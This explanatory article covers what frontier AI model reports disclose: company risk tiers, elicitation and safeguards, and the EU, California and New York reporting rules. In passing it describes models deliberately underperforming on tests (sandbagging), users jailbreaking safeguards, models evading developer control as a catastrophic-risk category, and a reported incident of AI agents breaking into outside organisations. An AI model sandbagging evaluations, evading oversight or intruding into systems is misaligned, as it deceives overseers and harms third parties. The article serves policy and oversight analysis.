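# What Published Frontier Model Reports Should Say About Risk Tiers, Elicitation and Outside Evaluations

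## What a model report is and how risk tiers work

A model report is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company describes what a new model can do, which severe harms it could make possible and what the company has done to prevent them. Companies usually publish one when they release a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the leading edge of capability. The report may be called a model card, system card, safety card or transparency report. In it, the company places the model on a scale of dangerous capability, and that placement determines which protections the company's own rules require.

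### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a common format for describing a new model's basic details, performance and evaluation results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes model cards as the most widely adopted attempt to make such reporting transparent.

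By 2025 the leading developers were using model reports to support claims about risk, citing the results of tests of weapons-related abilities. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models described a controlled trial of how much AI assistance helped people with acquiring and planning a biological weapon. OpenAI's report on o3 included a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, which OpenAI had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues observe that such reports look like scientific preprints but often omit basic details of method, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

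Since February 2026 Anthropic has also split its reporting between a system card, which accompanies a model's release, and a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally, and in it Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has more than sixty pages on the single threat of models working in high-stakes settings with goals their developers did not intend. Someone who wants the company's full position on a model may therefore need both documents.

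### Safety frameworks and their tiers

A company defines its risk tiers, and the safeguards that go with them, in a safety framework, a standing policy that applies across its models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025.

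A risk tier starts from a threat model, a plausible route by which a model could lead to catastrophe. The company works out what capabilities a model would need for that to happen and uses them to define the tier. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. A model that reaches the tier needs stronger safeguards, usually security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restrictions on what users can do with it.

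*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original framework defined capability levels and attached to each a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and that the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The current scales look less alike than their common origin might suggest.

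| Company and framework | Tiers | Threats covered | A chemical or biological tier, in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Four capability thresholds, without a common ladder | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
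| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High and Critical, in each category | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (as METR quoted it in December 2025) | Critical Capability Levels, in three sets: misuse, machine learning research and misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Uplift level 1: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

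OpenAI's risk tiers are the easiest to read as steps of increasing severity. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer ought to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It still uses ASL as a name for its present safeguards, but it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It now asks a developer whose model crosses a threshold for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This leaves more room for judgement,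 and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

The tiers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical threats to what tools available in 2021 could provide. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Fixed baselines prevent a new model from looking harmless merely because last year's model offered almost as much help. Because the baselines differ, two companies could test the same model and reach different tiers without either making a mistake.

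A tier can also mislead if the report doesn't name the version of the framework behind it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it. Anthropic changed its policy four times between February and July 2026.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on wording. Under version 3.4, a model can cross it in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must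 also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years in one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

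The words "observe or expect" soon became important because Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models it expected. Zinner (2026) reported in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company did so in a stock market filing of 10 November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected rate of progress. But someone who read only the system card would not learn that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

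### Tests, elicitation and safeguards

Developers run dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a tier. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. Before testing, a developer may set a rule-out threshold and a rule-in threshold. It will treat a score below the rule-out threshold as strong evidence that the capability is absent, and a score above the rule-in threshold as strong evidence that it is present. Scores between the two are inconclusive.

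Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who asks a model each question once, without tools, may miss some of what it can do, an error evaluators call under-elicitation. To reduce this risk, testers can allow more attempts, train the model further, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. They can also use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. A further complication is that a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

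Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

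Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Safeguards won't prevent all harm, and a few users will find ways around them. When a developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it should leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later changes, much as an engineer rates a lift for less weight than its cables can bear.

Few readers can check any of this themselves, and publishing some details would help attackers. External evaluators, who are people or organizations independent of the developer, can test the model or review the developer's evidence. For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend an attestation, in which the developer shows the details to an independent party and includes that party's statement in the model report.

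### Capability, risk and what safeguards leave behind

These terms help separate three claims that model reports often conflate: what the model can do, what risk it would pose without safeguards, and what risk remains with safeguards in place.

A claim about capability is the narrowest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI explains this to mean that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. This conclusion is about what Astra is able to do, and it does not settle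 how much damage would follow.

To judge how much risk a model's abilities create, a developer needs facts about the world outside the model, including how many people would want to misuse it, what they could already do without it, and which obstacles, such as obtaining materials or laboratory skills, would still stand in their way. A model may answer expert questions on virology very well and still add little danger if that knowledge isn't the hard part of building a weapon.

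Assessing residual risk also requires evidence of how well the safeguards work against people who try to defeat them. Anthropic's framework requires the company to assess, for each threat, the "leftover risk" after its mitigations. The policy distinguishes this absolute risk from marginal risk, which is how much a company's models add to the dangers already posed by other developers' AI. A company can argue that its models add relatively little even when the absolute risk is large, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it sees the absolute risk as significant.

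Readers can confuse the claims in either direction. A low score from a model tested with its safeguards on may reflect refusals rather than inability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing only such results can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once users found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. OpenAI treated a Critical rating as a reason for stronger safeguards and went on to prepare Astra's release, but a reader might make the opposite mistake and take Critical to mean that a model is unfit for release.

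Low risk also does not show that a model has stayed below a tier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single verdict on whether the models were "safe" would have hidden this disagreement.

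The frameworks do not always separate claims about capability from claims about risk. Google DeepMind's weapons tier refers to added expected harm, which is partly a judgement about risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access it has to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility, even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

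### What a reader should be able to find out

In a model report, the company should name the risk tier it assigned, the version of the framework it used and the evidence that decided the tier. It should also make clear whether the judgement concerns the reported model, a group of models or the company's expected progress, because the Mythos 5.2 case depended on that distinction.

**Why did it not assign the next tier up?** This is usually harder to answer, because the company has to argue that something is absent. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force. It said that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

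**How hard did the developers try to find the capability?** Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison set capability thresholds, but only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. A company that makes this commitment can still fall short. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps systematically.

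## What laws and company policies require a report to contain

Anthropic disclosed those gaps voluntarily. Developers of the largest models have also been legally required to report in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and will be in New York from January 2027. The EU's rules call for the most detail, but most of it goes to a regulator and developers don't have to publish it.

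### The full report under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

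In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance by other means. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

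The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that governs model reports. Signatories commit to sending a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the systemic risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

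Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed. The company must describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that relies on a classifier to block questions about weapons might have to write that its justification fails if users find a reliable way around the classifier. The AI Office can then watch for that event, and the company has to update its report if it happens.

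Measure 7.3 requires the company to give all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risk and to explain how it ran each test, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. The company must compare the model's scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where they exist. It must also report the risk with safeguards in place alongside the risk from the fully elicited model, which lets a regulator see how much of the company's case depends on the safeguards.

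The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company can't choose flattering samples because they are random, and a reader may notice from them that the model refused a task or that faulty software cut a test short. If a fault spoiled one run in ten, however, five random samples would miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must also supply any individual run that materially affected its understanding of the risk.

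Measure 7.3 also requires the company to describe the access and resources it gave its own evaluation teams and any independent external evaluators, though it can arrange for the external evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. An appendix to the Code treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. The AI Office can compare the time a company reports with that figure.

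The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and what new safeguards it plans. Other measures require a description of the model and its uses, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and any development that could alter the risks more widely, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

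None of these reporting measures explicitly requires the company to name the risk tier its model has reached. The Code covers tiers in its rules on safety frameworks, which normally require a company to define tiers by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The AI Office also receives the full framework. Since the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, it would struggle to write the justification under Measure 7.2 without mentioning them.

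Earlier drafts of the code do not clearly impose a stronger duty. One draft, as The Decoder described it, already paired a framework with a separate report, and would have made companies notify the EU of a model two weeks before training began. By March 2025, the chairs had decided against key performance indicators, which are set measures of whether a company is meeting a commitment. They wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The drafters may have merged some commitments as well as dropping others, so the lower number does not show that they once asked for more on tiers.

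### Delivery and updates

Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact passages only where national security law requires it.

A company can deliver its report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks. It doesn't have to contain the test results, so people could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence for the company's argument.

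A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples in Measure 7.6 include further training, access to new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident and better test methods. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment and the updated report.

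A company also has to update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. This doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and the company must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

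### How much of it the public sees

Measure 10.2 is much less demanding. It requires companies to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company can leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

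Suppose a company tests a model on 200 virology tasks, allows ten attempts at each and concludes that the model has not reached the company's weapons tier. The AI Office should receive the scores, the scoring method, the number of attempts, the testers' resources and at least five random samples. A public summary could arguably meet Measure 10.2 by reporting only that the model remained below the tier and naming the main safeguards. People outside the AI Office would then not know how many attempts the model was allowed, so they could not judge whether that was enough.

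Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. For example, random samples from a biology test might contain the instructions that the safeguards exist to block. That argument is much weaker for the number of attempts, the length of the test period or the conditions under which the company's case would fail, but the Code doesn't require a company to publish those either. It also doesn't require the company to show where it has removed something.

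The gap puts a heavy burden on the AI Office, which the AI Act requires to keep what it receives confidential. The chairs recognised this when the Commission published the Code. They supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments.

### California's and New York's laws

In California, by contrast, the main report is public from the start. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the state's law as the first in the United States on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

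California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its fullest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime while acting without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

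A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework;
- the results of those assessments;
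- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A developer can put all of this in a system card. The statute does not mention elicitation, sample outputs or the time testers had. It encourages but does not require developers to meet or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures.

According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the transparency report would cover "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained". The enacted law doesn't mention thresholds in its requirements for that report. It requires a summary of the results, which a company could reasonably take to include the tier. The law does require a large developer's published framework to explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds.

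California's rule on redactions is stricter than the EU's rule on public summaries. A developer may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers of a Californian report should therefore at least be able to tell that something is missing.

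A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the requirement applies at deployment. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements while considering the bill.

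New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets nearly the same requirements for model reports. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the same four summaries, sets the same rules on redaction and also allows companies to use a system card. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company had to comply with it as of December 2026.

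New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company can report on internal use less often than every three months only if an office within the state's Department of Financial Services agrees, whereas California lets the company set another reasonable schedule itself. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its identity, ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require more detail later without a new law.

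Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that reported a low score after weak testing would not obviously break this rule if it believed the result. It might break the rule if it told the public that the model lacked the capability while knowing that its testers had found higher scores with better methods.

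### What the companies promise to publish

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments in their current frameworks vary a good deal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most specific list for individual releases. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each category of risk and its reasons for deploying. If the model exceeds the High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about its safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise these disclosures, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

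Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on the company's periodic Risk Reports. These cover some internal models, which gives the public more information than the laws require. California would let the company share that information only with the Office of Emergency Services. The drawback of periodic reports is that the fullest account of a new model's risk may appear months after its system card.

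Google DeepMind makes a narrower promise. If one of its models reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. Google also publishes model cards, but this clause in its framework does not commit it to tell the public about such a case.

These promises can overlap with the formal rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has let California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. "We will publish" is easier to enforce than "we aim to share", so a cautious company has a reason to prefer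 the weaker phrase.

The same law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. This rule could apply to changes like Anthropic's repeated revisions in 2026 and the rewrite that OpenAI began that summer.

### Late, missing and thin reports

Before any of these laws applied, several companies released prominent models without a report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. Before the card appeared, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. Outside experts criticised the published card for its lack of detail.

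OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a report, and researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, but it had not published the results. xAI published a model card in August.

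A different part of the Californian law would apply to each of the three replies. Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computing power used to train it, including later modifications, whatever the company calls it. An "experimental" release is also likely to count as deployment if outsiders can use the model. But the law exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might argue that a public preview qualifies. xAI's reply would be the weakest, because the law requires a company to publish a summary of the results by the time it releases the model.

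When the California Legislature passed the bill, it found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

Senate Bill 53 is better at preventing missing reports than uninformative ones, because a summary can be short and leave out the test methods as long as it truthfully covers the four required subjects.

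### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce risks and impose fines. Article 101 caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

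The AI Office used its investigatory powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright.

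Some press accounts mix up the Commission's questions about training data with its questions about safety. Arab48 wrote that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and added that the requests did not establish any violation. According to Mondaq, the more than 30 companies were asked about training data, and the Commission had not named the developers it asked about safety.

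*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. According to Euronews, the office considered the documents that the companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. It is unclear from this second-hand account whether those documents included the Model Reports under the Code. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

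A company that receives a request under Article 91 risks a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported.

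The American penalties are small by comparison. In California only the attorney general can bring a case, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced this from $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. New York will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement.

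The main duties and promises stood as follows in December 2026.

| Rule or policy | Who reports | What the report must contain | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measures 7.1 to 7.7 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Reasons for proceeding, full test results, elicitation, at least five random samples per relevant evaluation, testers' access and resources, safeguards | AI Office | By market release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
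| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | The same companies | Updated report with a list of changes | AI Office | After material changes; normally every six months for the most capable models |
| EU Code, Measure 10.2 | The same companies | High-level descriptions of risk results and safeguards | Public | Only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk; no fixed date |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments, results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | Public | At or before deployment, since 1 January 2026 |
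| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same public summaries as in California, and a summary of internal-use risk | Public; Department of Financial Services for internal use | From 1 January 2027: at or before deployment; every three months or as agreed for internal use |
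| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Risk Report on all publicly deployed models and some internal ones | Public | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Scope of testing, capability results, reasons for deployment; safeguards for models above High | Public, with redactions | For major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Relevant information about a model that reaches a critical level and poses unmitigated, material risk | Government authorities | When the company makes that assessment; an aim, without a deadline |

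## How an assessed risk is mapped to a tier

Under all of these rules, the company decides which tier its own model has reached. A report should set out every step from the harm the company fears to the safeguards it chooses, because a reader who doubts the final tier may accept all the test scores but think the company tested for the wrong thing.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a convenient guide to the steps because it defines one of its tiers, the cyber tier, with a number. A model reaches that tier once it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR wrote the framework for an imaginary company, drawing mainly on the EU Code, and cautions that its safeguards may not be sufficient. The scores and probabilities below for the company's model are invented.

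### From a harmful scenario to a test score

The company should first describe a scenario that states who causes the harm, by what means and on what scale. In one of METR's scenarios, a model discovers several exploits on the level of those behind the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks. A worm built from them spreads through critical systems and does billions of dollars of damage before defenders can respond. The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires scenarios for every systemic risk a company identifies, but lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them.

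OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three cyber scenarios: a worm that attacks a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. OpenAI withholds its biological scenarios because they could help attackers, but it discloses that they exist and that it showed them to selected outsiders. If a company leaves its scenarios out altogether, readers can't judge whether its tests are relevant. For example, a model's success at breaking into small websites would be poor evidence about the worm scenario.

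The company then has to identify the capability the scenario depends on and explain which obstacle the model would remove. In METR's example, the obstacle is skilled labour. Damaging attacks currently need teams of experts, so a model becomes dangerous when it can do their work for the same cost or less. OpenAI's biological tests rest on the hypothesis that novices struggle mainly with laboratory skills, especially the practical knowledge scientists rarely write down. Outside biologists can dispute that hypothesis only if the company publishes its reasoning.

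*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to measure a capability. A company can compare the new model with an earlier one it has already assessed. It can test for a particular bottleneck, such as laboratory skills. Or it can simulate much of the scenario, for example by asking novices to carry out a series of laboratory steps with and without the model. A simulation depends least on guessing the right bottleneck, but it usually takes more time and people.

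When a company turns a description of a tier into a measurement, it can leave out part of the description. METR's measurable version of the cyber tier, for example, omits the description's condition on cost. A model that solved the eight-hour challenges at ten times the price of a human expert would reach the measured tier without matching the description. METR also notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A report should give both the description and the measurement so that readers can spot such gaps.

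Suppose the imaginary company gives its model 40 challenges of about eight hours each, and the model solves 18 of them, or 45%. That is below the threshold, but with only 40 challenges, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. A report that gave the 45% without the number of challenges would make the result look much more certain than it is.

The company also has to explain how it scored refusals. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, to get an upper bound on what the model knew, and the score rose to 90%. A reader who saw only the first score would have wrongly concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

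### What Measure 4.1 requires of a tier

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires tiers to be measurable and based on capability, and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

The first condition allows a company to add other factors, such as a model's tendency to behave in certain ways or an estimate of risk, but capability has to be part of the definition. This makes it harder to give a very capable model a low tier just because its safeguards seem to work. Safeguards can fail after release, and the model will still have the capability.

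A tier is measurable if different people who look at the same results would usually place the model in the same tier. METR's eight-hour line comes close to this. Microsoft, by contrast, sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical using what it calls qualitative thresholds, which it values for their flexibility. In the wording METR quotes, a model rates "high" for weapons if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to certain kinds of people. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is meaningful. Measure 4.1 does not require measurements to be numerical, so the AI Office may have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

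Companies must define a tier that their models have not reached, so that they always have safeguards planned for when a model reaches the next tier. METR's draft notes that a company whose models have already reached its first biological tier needs a second one. Under the Code, companies should also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give ranges or probabilities, but must state their assumptions.

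A company can use criteria other than tiers where tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four risks the Code specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The company must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, because a model could fall just below the limit for each of the four risks and still worry a regulator.

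A report should quote a tier's wording as well as its name. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records how Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To reach the threshold under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and it may be one, but "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in reports written before and after it.

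### How the safety margin works

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The company has to take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
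- The safeguards may not work as well as expected, because people get around them, switch them off or turn them against their purpose.

The imaginary company's model scored 45%. Suppose that outside testers scored about eight percentage points higher with the company's earlier models than its own testers did, and that the company expects better tools to add five points before its next assessment. The allowance for a faulty assessment raises the score to 53%, and the allowance for later improvement raises it to 58%. The company should therefore treat the tier as reached, even though its model failed more than half of the challenges. This addition is crude, but it lets readers see the size of each allowance and dispute it.

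Uncertainty about safeguards affects how much protection the company can count on after it assigns the tier, but not the score itself. If testers got past the filters in 2 of 100 attempts, the company should allow for attackers succeeding more often, because they will have more time and can share what they find.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. One company could allow two points and another twenty, and both could call their margin appropriate. If a report omits the margin, readers can't tell whether a model is well below a tier or only just under it.

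### From the tier to a decision about release

A company's framework should specify which safeguards each tier requires. For METR's cyber tier, the company needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. It needs this before it develops a model that reaches the tier, so it has to forecast when that will happen rather than wait for a test result. Before it gives outsiders access, it must also check the identity of people who want advanced cyber help, monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

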